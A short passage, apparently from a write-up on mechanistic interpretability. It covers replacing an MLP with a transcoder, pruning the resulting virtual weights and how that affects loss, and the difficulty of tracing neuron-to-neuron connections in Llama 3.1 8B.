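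They then replaced the MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned the model's 2.9 million weights into 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but about 50 million connections remained for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better units would help more than filtering the connections better.

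Using neurons instead of learned features doesn't avoid the problem, because neurons in different layers also connect through the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, any two layers have about 206 million pairs of neurons, all linked through the same 4,096 dimensions. Tracing one prompt at a time, as Arora and colleagues do, avoids part of the problem, since a neuron that is inactive on that prompt contributes nothing to later neurons. But the resulting diagram applies only to that prompt. To show that one neuron drives another in general, a researcher would need to remove the connection and measure whether the model's predictions change across varied text.
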